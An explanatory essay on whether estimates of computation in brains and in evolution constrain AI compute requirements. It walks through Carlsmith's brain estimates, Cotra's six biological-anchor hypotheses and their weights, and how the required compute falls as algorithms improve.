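# Do estimates of the computation in brains and evolution constrain what AGI will require?

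## The question and the quantities involved

A biological anchor is a biological quantity used as the starting point for estimating how much computation a machine with human-level intelligence will need. Researchers have mostly used two: the computation a human brain performs each second, and the total computation performed by the nervous systems of all the animals that lived while the human brain was evolving. The brain is an appealing starting point because, for most of the history of AI, it was the only working example of general intelligence that anyone could inspect. It is less clear whether knowing either quantity helps anyone estimate how much computation a machine will need.

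The modern dispute is between Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2020 Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote a draft report called *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. She used estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution to build a probability distribution over the compute (the amount of computation) needed to train a transformative AI, and she let that requirement fall as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, replied in 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long imaginary dialogue. He argued that the requirement depends on how much the builders know about making minds, and that machines will use computation so differently from brains that the biological figures are no guide to how much they will need.

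Yudkowsky and Cotra write about slightly different targets. Yudkowsky's is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general intelligence at about the human level or above. Cotra's is transformative AI, which is defined by its effect, an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Many specialized systems together might have that effect even if none of them was generally intelligent, and the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Cotra thinks this may be the more likely route. But her calculation is for a single system, trained in one run, that can do roughly what a human mind can do, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by AGI. The difference between the definitions is also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, which spans factors of thousands or more.

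### Units, parameters and the two costs of a model

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.5 is one FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine, ranked first in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list, reached about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard test. Numbers this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10¹⁷ is four orders of magnitude larger than 10¹³, which means it is ten thousand times as large.

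Current AI systems are neural networks, in effect very long formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had about 10¹¹ of them. A procedure called gradient descent finds their values. The computer compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would shrink the error, moves each parameter a little that way, and repeats the process with another example. For instance, a toy network might have one parameter, *w*, and output *w* times its input. If *w* starts at 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, then the output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is −16. The slope is negative, so increasing *w* reduces the error. Increasing it by a tenth of the slope's size brings *w* to 2.6 and the output to 5.2. The next step brings *w* to 2.92,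 and further steps bring it closer to 3. A real training run does this for billions of parameters at once, over an enormous number of examples.

A model requires computation both to train and to run. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the model, and running compute is the FLOP/s that a finished model, or a brain, uses while it works. ResNet-152, a network that classifies images, takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more, according to figures that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith collected in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could classify 100,000 pictures per second with the finished network, but it would need nearly three hours to train it.

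### How much computation a brain performs

Estimates of the brain's computation in FLOP/s usually aim to find how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work as a brain, given suitable software. Any such figure is a conversion, because brains do not multiply floating-point numbers.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early attempt. He began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, because scientists understood it better than any other large neural circuit and because he knew what similar work cost a computer. About a million fibers run from the retina down the optic nerve, and each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, put the cost of one such detection in a robot-vision program at about 100 instructions, and the retina's speed at about ten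 images per second. The sum is then

10⁶ fibers × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ operations per second.

The step from retina to brain is rougher. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons, a factor of about 10,000, and got 10¹³ operations per second. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the 1970s he had got 10¹² by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in circuits.

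Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina also anticipates where a moving object is going and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Carlsmith estimated that running neural networks trained to predict the firing of retinal cells would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, which is as much as Moravec had estimated for the entire brain. He doubts that the retina's functions require that much, because the networks predict individual pulses, nobody had yet established how small such a network could be, and an image classifier that does a good deal of visual work at ten pictures a second uses only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

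In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil instead counted connections. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, two thousand times Moravec's 1988 figure. Most published estimates have this form. Carlsmith found that they differ mainly in their values for the number of connections and the firing rate, so agreement among them is poor evidence that the approach is right.

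Carlsmith's own investigation, for Open Philanthropy, was the most thorough of these attempts and the one Cotra drew on. He consulted more than 30 experts and worked through four methods:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons, and what it takes to model them | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Networks that do part of the visual cortex's work | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
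| | Networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | The brain's 20 watts, and the least energy that erasing a bit can take | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information, compared with computer hardware | 10¹⁴ or less on one comparison; 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ on another |

He puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which rests on a short calculation. A neuron signals by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fiber to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse pushes the receiving neuron toward or away from firing, by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer model does this with one addition, adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total. One spike at one synapse therefore takes about one FLOP, so the FLOP/s required is about the number of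 spikes arriving at synapses each second. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes per second, which would take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The firing rate accounts for most of the difference from Kurzweil's estimate. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but they cannot all do so for long, because spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy supply of the human cortex allows an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body does, so the average cannot be anywhere near Kurzweil's 200.

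One FLOP per spike may be too little. A spike's effect on the next neuron unfolds over time, the branches of a neuron may do some processing themselves, and synapses change as the brain learns. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover these processes, which raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons to model when it fires, which gives the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He adds little for the brain's other signals, such as those that travel by slow chemical diffusion. Many of them matter to behavior, but most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes, so they probably involve less computation.

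The middle of this range in orders of magnitude is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is also Carlsmith's central figure. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. These figures estimate how much computation would be enough. Carlsmith compares himself to someone who plans a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

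Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimates are very uncertain. He is not a neuroscientist, his interviewees may have favored low figures, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and alter everything, and still could not work out how the chip organizes its processing. Estimates also depend heavily on how much biological detail a model has to include. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a brain would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if modeling populations of neurons is enough, and 10⁴³ if the emulation has to model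 single molecules. The low end seems much more plausible than the high end, because a machine only has to match what the brain accomplishes and can ignore most of its chemistry. But 10¹⁵ is still an informed guess, and few people who have studied the subject would be surprised if the true figure were a hundred times higher or lower.

### What happened when the hardware arrived

Combining an estimate of the brain's computation with a graph of computer speeds seems to give a date for human-level AI. Yudkowsky opens his dialogue with such a forecast. His imaginary Moravec of 1988 expects supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, and therefore expects "strong AI" at about the same time. In a footnote, Yudkowsky says that Moravec got the hardware forecast nearly right and that supercomputers reached that speed in 2008.

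Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate sooner than that, in 2002. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* records that the Earth Simulator, a Japanese machine for climate research, performed 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in June of that year, almost five times the speed of the previous leader. According to TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) announcement, IBM's Roadrunner then became the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That speed is Carlsmith's central estimate and a hundred times Moravec's. AGI did not follow in either case.

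Moravec's actual forecast was more careful than the imaginary one, because he had concluded by the mid-1980s that nobody was likely to devote a supercomputer to AI. *Mind Children* instead predicted humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years, as Moravec (1998) recounts in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*. That date, 2028, has not yet arrived, but the cheap hardware also came early. By 2020, about $10,000 bought a single V100 graphics chip capable of up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten times the requirement given in *Mind Children*, and people who owned one still did not have a humanlike machine. On either reading of Moravec, then, hardware as fast as his estimate of the brain was not enough.

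The brain may do more computation than he thought, since even LineShine falls well short of 10²¹ FLOP/s, but the true figure would then be far above the range Carlsmith finds most plausible. A simpler explanation is that a fast computer does nothing intelligent without the right program. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this, but Moravec believed that a lack of computing power was holding the field back and that the software would come once researchers had the machines. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had taken the opposite view in the early 1970s, when he held that computers were already fast enough and that AI lacked a few theoretical breakthroughs. Yudkowsky's diagnosis, that the failed forecast left out what the builders know, is closer to McCarthy's view.

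### Adding the cost of producing a mind

The obvious fix is to count the computation needed to produce a mind as well as to run one. Machine learning makes it possible to try to calculate this, because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write directly. Part of the difficulty of finding the right program can then be measured in FLOP. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, which summarizes Cotra's report for lay readers, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error, whose cost depends on the size of the model and how much computation each try takes.

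The brain estimate still matters for estimating training computation, because training a model means running it many times. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played about five million games against itself. Suppose a model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of experience and needs 10¹² seconds of experience to perform well. Training it then takes at least 10²⁷ FLOP. If the model has to be a hundred times larger, training takes at least a hundred times as much computation, and more if a larger model also needs more experience. An error in the brain estimate therefore leads to an error in the training estimate.

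The repair adds the assumption that someone who can pay for the computation can also arrange the training, with enough data and a workable way of scoring each try. Karnofsky concedes that this may be prohibitively difficult for the hardest tasks. The figure of 10¹² seconds was also made up for the example. How fast a brain runs does not determine how much experience a machine of the same size will need, so Cotra had to look elsewhere for that figure. She used six hypotheses, whose assumptions range from training on the scale of one human childhood to a repeat of all the computation in animal evolution.

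## How the 2020 report turns biology into a range of required compute

Each of the six hypotheses estimates the same quantity, the compute needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, expresses each estimate as a probability distribution because the inputs are too uncertain for a single number. She weights the six distributions by how plausible she finds them and adds them up to get her 2020 requirements distribution. She calculates the lower requirements of later years from that distribution.

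Four of the hypotheses start from the brain's running compute and use it to work out how large a model would have to be and how much compute training it would take. The lifetime and evolution hypotheses take total training compute directly from biology and assume nothing about the model's size.

### The size of the model

Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra supposes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, and she explained why in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. A transformative model does not have to do everything a brain does, which might reduce the compute it needs by a factor of ten. But engineers tend to do about a hundred times worse than evolution. A camera has fewer pixels than an eye and takes more energy to manufacture. Solar panels convert sunlight into energy better than leaves do but are far more expensive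 to make. Together, the two adjustments raise the estimate by a factor of ten.

Neither number comes from a measurement of AI systems, and Cotra allows that the true factor could be about a thousand times larger or smaller. One rough check is to compare existing models with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. By her estimate, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She saw no obvious conflict between this estimate and what the models could do, but there is no agreed way to compare a language model with an insect.

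She states the result as 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, because a computer can run the same model quickly or slowly. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person processes in one second. Epoch AI, a research group that summarized the report in 2022, quotes her example of a language model that reads a thousand times faster than people, who read three or four words per second. If the model runs on a machine performing a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain, it uses as much computation per subjective second as the brain does.

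Cotra next estimates how many parameters such a model would have. In most networks of 2020, each parameter accounted for 1 to 100 FLOP per input. She assumes that a transformative model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. She bases this range on how often a synapse in the brain receives a spike (0.1 to 2 times per second), how fast people speak (about 2.5 words per second), and how long they take to react to something (about a quarter of a second). Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters.

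Cotra's central estimate uses about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. This is somewhat fewer than the middle of the range would give, because researchers would try to limit the number of parameters, since smaller models need less data. It is about 1,700 times GPT-3's 175 billion and slightly less than the number of synapses in a human brain. The near match with the synapse count is not independent evidence for the estimate, because Carlsmith's figure for the brain's computation came largely from counting synapses.

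### The training formula

The cost of training depends on how many data points the model needs and how much computation each one takes. Cotra writes this as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's running compute in FLOP per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that yield one useful data point. F × H is therefore the computation spent on each data point. K × P^α is the number of data points, where P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that describe how the need for data has grown with the size of past models.

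The exponent α matters because a transformative model would be much larger than any model researchers had trained. If α were 1, a model with twice as many parameters would need twice as much data. At Cotra's central value of 0.8, it would need about 1.7 times as much. Learning theory tends to suggest a value of 1, while the experiments she consulted gave values from about 0.4 to 1.4, depending on the tasks and on how the experimenters measured data needs. Two versions of the formula that give the same data requirement at GPT-3's size, one with an exponent of 1 and the other with 0.8, give requirements that differ by a factor of more than four at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

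Take a model that gets one data point from every 32 seconds of experience, which is the middle of Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis. F is 10¹⁶ and P is 3 × 10¹⁴. With α at 0.8, P^α is about 3.8 × 10¹¹. In a smaller example elsewhere in the report, Cotra sets K at 1,700. With that value, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter, and the training compute is

10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP.

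Cotra's median for this hypothesis is about 10³¹, which is twenty times lower. Some mismatch is expected because she multiplied whole distributions, and some of them are lopsided or depend on one another (a model with more running compute also has more parameters). The median of the product therefore need not equal the product of the medians. The value of K also comes from a different example. The calculation still shows why the numbers are so large.

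An error in the brain estimate affects this result twice, because F also determines P. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as Carlsmith estimated, F is ten times as large and training needs about six times as many data points, so training takes about sixty times as much compute.

### How much experience makes one data point

H depends on how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. When a language model predicts the next word, the training program can score the prediction at once. A program that plays StarCraft, a strategy game, may have to finish a ten-minute match before it has a win or a loss to learn from. Someone solving a hard problem in a mathematics textbook might work for an hour before checking the answer in the back. Cotra told Filan that evolution is at the far extreme, where one data point is an animal's life up to the time it reproduces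 or fails to.

Training compute is proportional to the horizon length, H. The same model needs 3,600 times as much compute to train if each data point takes an hour instead of a second. Cotra called H "my biggest source of uncertainty" and considered every value from one second to several years plausible. She could not take the value from existing systems, because horizons grow as researchers attempt harder tasks. Programs that played Atari games in 2015 had horizons of about seven seconds, and by 2020 programs for more complicated games had horizons of minutes.

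Cotra's argument for long horizons begins with how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players reach their level in a few years. GPT-3 trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years. A machine that transforms the economy would have to learn new jobs, or new branches of science, about as quickly as people do. Gradient descent is still far less efficient than that after decades of use, and she doubted that researchers could design a much better learning procedure by hand.

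They might instead use meta-learning, in which gradient descent finds a model that has its own, faster way of learning. Cotra thinks that evolution did something similar. Over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years, natural selection favored animals that learned well. If it takes a generation to find out which of two animals learns better, comparing two models might take as much experience. Such training might put many copies of a model into simulated worlds, where they would compete and cooperate for several subjective years at a time, running much faster than real time.

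Cotra uses the formula to explain why meta-learning had so far achieved little. Suppose researchers want a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumes that each data point takes an hour of play, and that the model must be between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with about 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Training would then take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody had spent that much on training such a model, so its absence does not show that meta-learning fails.

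Inferring the length of a horizon from the length of a generation relies on an analogy with an obvious weakness. Natural selection takes at least a generation, but a programmer can score a model at any point. Cotra gives several ways researchers might exploit this. They can train a model to imitate experts, or have people reward actions that tend to work out well later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. They can also break a long piece of reasoning into short steps and train the model on those. Some skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones without further training, as the rules of arithmetic do from small numbers to large ones.

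Cotra thought it likely that networks trained on short-horizon tasks, which last minutes or less, could automate more than 5% of economically valuable labor or make it much more efficient. Her examples include customer service, routine programming and factory work such as painting and gluing. A customer service model could learn to predict ordinary text, then train on transcripts of real calls, and then improve through customers' ratings.

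Most training would combine short and long experiences, so H is an average. In one of Cotra's examples, a simulated figure has to learn both to control its limbs and that walking left for a long time earns a reward. It needs many short attempts to learn limb control, which is complicated, but only a few long ones to learn the rule about walking left, which is simple. If 999 data points in every 1,000 take one second and the other takes 10,000 seconds, the average is about 11 seconds. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, but it beat strong players because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre long-term strategy.

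The average can just as easily be long. If 1% of the training data must be year-long experiences, H is nearly four days, however short the others are. Cotra also tried a model in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. H is then 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knew the right share for a transformative model, and choices that look reasonable change H by a factor of more than 100,000.

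She divided the possible values into three ranges and made each one a hypothesis. The distribution of model sizes is the same in all three.

- **Short horizon:** 1 second to 17 minutes per data point, with a median of 32 seconds. Median training compute is about 10³¹ FLOP.
- **Medium horizon:** 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of about 9 hours. Median training compute is about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.
- **Long horizon:** 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year. Median training compute is about 10³⁸ FLOP.

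Cotra admits that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. The horizons rise by a factor of 1,000 from each hypothesis to the next, but the medians rise by about 3,000, so differences smaller than a factor of ten probably mean little. A later review, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, concluded that it is quite hard to turn horizon lengths into quantitative predictions of training compute, though the idea might still give useful qualitative insight. That seems right, because the concept explains why a long task might take a lot of compute to learn but gives researchers no way to measure H for a task that no machine has learned.

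### Counting one lifetime

A much simpler calculation counts the computation a brain performs while a person grows into a competent adult. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. This is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. If machine learning were as efficient as a child's learning, a transformative model would already have been cheap to train in 2020.

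Cotra thinks that training a model is less efficient than human learning, so she raises the figure by a factor of 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP. One reason is that existing models had used far more than a lifetime's experience without becoming transformative. GPT-3's training data would fill about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar's games would fill 10,000 lifetimes. Another reason is that babies may start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a rough grasp of faces, language or how objects move. Third, Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, found that manufactured devices usually take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. Cotra regards training a mind as more like manufacturing a device than running one. Even so, she describes the choice of 1,000 as somewhat arbitrary.

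She doubted the lifetime hypothesis even after this adjustment. A model with 10¹⁵ parameters would have to learn from far less data than existing trends suggest it would need, even if every data point took less than a second. The hypothesis could still be right if a model much smaller than the brain were enough and could learn from data points lasting 1 to 10 seconds. But such a model would run on 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, at least a thousand times less than the brain estimate, and she saw little reason to expect engineers to outdo evolution by so much. The hypothesis could also be right if researchers discovered how to make models learn from data about as efficiently as a baby does, but she knew of no plausible way to do that quickly.

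### Using the genome to count parameters

A person's genes are instructions for growing a brain that can learn, and they do not specify the strength of every synapse. The whole genome is only about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. Evolution searched among these short instructions, which is a much smaller task than searching among all possible brains, and perhaps researchers could do the same.

On the genome hypothesis, the model still uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, but it has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 400,000 times fewer than in the three hypotheses above. A model with fewer parameters needs fewer data points, which reduces the training compute. But Cotra assumes that each data point takes between 1 and 32 years, because the model has to learn the abilities that evolution selected over whole generations. The small number of parameters offsets this very long horizon, so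 the median is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, slightly less than for the medium-horizon hypothesis.

Cotra doubts that anyone could build such a model soon. Ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and this one would perform millions. Designing it might require researchers to understand how genes direct the growth of a brain, or to invent something equally good. Gradient descent might also be bad at finding the right values in such a compact design. She argues that if the model were easy to design, researchers would already be using it, because it would save them a lot of money.

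Cotra finds it more plausible that the genome's size might indicate how many long experiences an ordinary network needs, with shorter ones supplying the rest of its training. But the video game example counts against this version as well. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If researchers needed only one hour-long data point for each byte of the mouse's genome, training the mouse-like model would have cost between $2 million and $3 million. Several groups that had tried meta-learning by 2020 could have afforded that, yet no such model existed. This is decent evidence against the genome hypothesis, though it depends on Cotra's guesses about how large the model has to be and how long each data point takes.

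### Counting all of evolution

The evolution hypothesis gives the highest compute requirement. On this hypothesis, researchers' methods would be no better than natural selection at finding intelligence, so they would have to use as much computation as all the nervous systems in the history of animals did.

To estimate the total, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that animals were doing at any one moment. Neurons probably appeared when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the other number she looks at nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive today. One species has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumes that a nematode performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s. The calculation is then

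10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra estimates the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence by treating the typical animal in evolutionary history as the size of a nematode. Nematodes are so numerous that their total computation is about as large as that of all living people, which is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s (7 × 10⁹ brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each). Humans have also been numerous for only a tiny part of that history, whereas animals with very small nervous systems have probably been abundant throughout.

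Cotra had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of the others, and every number in the calculation is rough. The number of nematodes alone is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked the total by a different method. They estimated the energy that the Earth received from the Sun over the period, and calculated how much computation it could have supported if living things used energy as efficiently as a human brain does. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the efficiency of the whole human body. They intended both as upper limits, because they assumed that most life computes less efficiently than people do. Both limits are slightly below Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP, so her figure may be too high, but only by a small factor compared with the other uncertainties.

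Cotra thinks researchers are unlikely to need so much computation. Evolution did not minimize computation. The number of worms depends on food and space, and a much smaller population might have been enough to evolve intelligence. Natural selection is also a noisy test, since a clever animal can die by accident, and researchers could design less noisy tests. They had already made substantial progress on recognizing objects and controlling movement, which animals were under strong pressure to evolve, with far less computation than evolution used. On these figures, AlphaStar's whole training run took as much computation as a hundredth of a second of animal history. If AI research were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which resembled tiny jellyfish.

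She still kept the median at 10⁴¹ FLOP, although her distribution extends further below that value than above it. The count leaves out everything before true neurons evolved, and simulating the simplest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She called leaving the median unchanged "an easy fudge" to compensate for these omissions. Whether 10⁴¹ FLOP is a true upper limit on the requirement depends on what else researchers would have to simulate.

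### Removing what companies could already afford

Some of the distributions are so wide that they include amounts of compute that companies had already used by 2020. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. If a transformative model needed only that much compute, or even a hundred times more, Cotra would have expected some company to have trained one already, or at least to have made models with a huge economic effect. This efficient-markets argument assumes that investors do not leave large, obvious profits unclaimed for long.

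She uses it to change all six distributions. She gives no probability to any requirement below 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷, she reduces the probability by an amount that shrinks steadily with each factor of ten, so that a requirement of 10²⁵ keeps about half of its original probability. She makes no reduction above 10²⁷, and then scales up each distribution so that it adds up to 100% again.

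The change affects the lifetime hypothesis most, removing about 30% of its probability and raising its median from about 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The short-horizon hypothesis loses about 10% of its probability, and each of the others loses less than 5%.

Cotra bases this adjustment on what companies had failed to build, not on biology. It lowers the probability of a range that includes 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation in one human lifetime. Someone who accepted all her biological estimates but had less faith in companies' foresight would have a different distribution at the low end.

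The evidence also weakens faster than it might seem as the amount of compute rises. DeepMind and OpenAI had both tried training runs of around 10²³ FLOP, with AlphaStar and GPT-3, and neither produced a transformative model. By 2020 nobody had tried 10²⁶. For runs of that size, the argument depends on companies recognizing the opportunity and paying for it, but most had no idea what such a model could do. Cotra allows for some of this by making the adjustment weaker for larger amounts. Still, the success of small runs might be as informative as the failure to try large ones. If a transformative model needed 10³⁸ FLOP, it would be somewhat surprising that 10²³ was already enough to write fluent English, but Cotra doesn't lower the probability of very high requirements to reflect this.

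### Combining the hypotheses

Cotra's last step is to assign each hypothesis a weight, which is her probability that the compute that would have been needed in 2020 follows that hypothesis's distribution.

| Hypothesis | What determines the training compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized model, up to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
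| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A roughly brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | No estimate | None | 10% |

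Later summaries do not always match these figures. Epoch AI gives the short-horizon hypothesis 15%, with a median of 10³², and the long-horizon hypothesis 20%, with a median of 10³⁷. In his 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander counts five anchors and puts evolution at 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt attribute that number to Ege Erdil, who also started his estimate from sunlight but assumed that life computes at the greatest efficiency physics allows.

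Cotra treats the long-horizon hypothesis as a cautious default. It assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, training experiences as long as an animal's generation, and no shortcuts that might shorten them. She gives an 80% probability that this much compute, or less, would have been enough. It might not be enough if gradient descent would get stuck before finding a good model, or if the brain does much more computation than Carlsmith thinks. She finds a probability as low as one third understandable, but not one much lower.

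Most of that 80% goes to hypotheses that require less compute. She considers medium horizons the most likely because researchers could probably shorten the training experiences somewhat, but perhaps not from months to minutes. The short-horizon hypothesis gets 20%, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute used in training. The lifetime hypothesis gets only 5%, mainly because machines had consistently needed many more examples than people did. She assigns 10% to the genome hypothesis and the remaining 15% to long horizons.

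The 10% in the bottom row is for the possibility that even repeating evolution would not be enough. Cotra can see a case for 25% but not for 50% or more. A training run of 10⁴¹ FLOP is large enough for a model a hundred million times the size of those in use in 2020, with far more data than the trends call for. She doubts that even experts could say with confidence that such a run would fail, since hardly anyone has thought about what it would do. She has no estimate of how much compute would be enough if it did fail, so she doesn't assign this 10% to any particular amount. Her forecast assumes that, in this case, transformative AI does not arrive this century.

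These weights are judgments, and Cotra told Filan they were the most subjective part of the exercise. Nearly all the criticism she had received was about them. Some people thought the lifetime hypothesis was correct, and others thought transformative AI would take at least as much computation as evolution did. When she gave every hypothesis the same weight, the median of her forecast did not change much, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed considerably. Equal weights would more than triple the share of the lifetime hypothesis, the one most likely to put the requirement within reach of companies in the early 2020s.

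The finished distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Its middle is near the medium-horizon median, but the figures on either side are so far apart that the choice of hypothesis matters much more than the details of any one calculation. Cotra told Filan that the brain's FLOP/s was the most important number to get right, because it enters into every hypothesis, and that the horizon length came next. The horizon length may have more effect on the width of the distribution, though. Under the report's formula, Carlsmith's main range for the brain, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, changes the training compute by about seven orders of magnitude, while the range of horizons, from one second to 32 years, changes it by nine.

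## How the report lets the requirement fall as algorithms improve

The 2020 requirements distribution applies only to 2020 algorithms, so Cotra shifts it toward lower amounts of compute for each later year. The shift can put some probability below 10²³ FLOP, a range she had ruled out for 2020. The shortcomings of models trained by 2020 are weak evidence about what the same compute could do with 2040 methods.

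Her forecast compares each year's requirement with the compute that someone could afford for a single training run that year. Halving the requirement therefore has the same effect as doubling the budget.

### Steady improvement and breakthroughs

Cotra considers two kinds of algorithmic progress. Most of it is incremental, with researchers refining a network's design or training procedure and saving some compute each time. There may also be a breakthrough, by which she means a discovery that makes it broadly feasible to train a transformative model when doing so had been impossible or astronomically expensive.

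She models incremental progress with a halving time, the time in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result by half:

requirement after t years = 2020 requirement ÷ 2^(t ÷ halving time)

With a halving time of 2 years, for example, the requirement falls to 1/32 of its original value after 10 years. Cotra doesn't expect the halving to continue forever, so she caps the total reduction under each hypothesis, and the curve flattens as it approaches the cap. Yudkowsky later challenged the steady discount by extrapolating it back to earlier decades.

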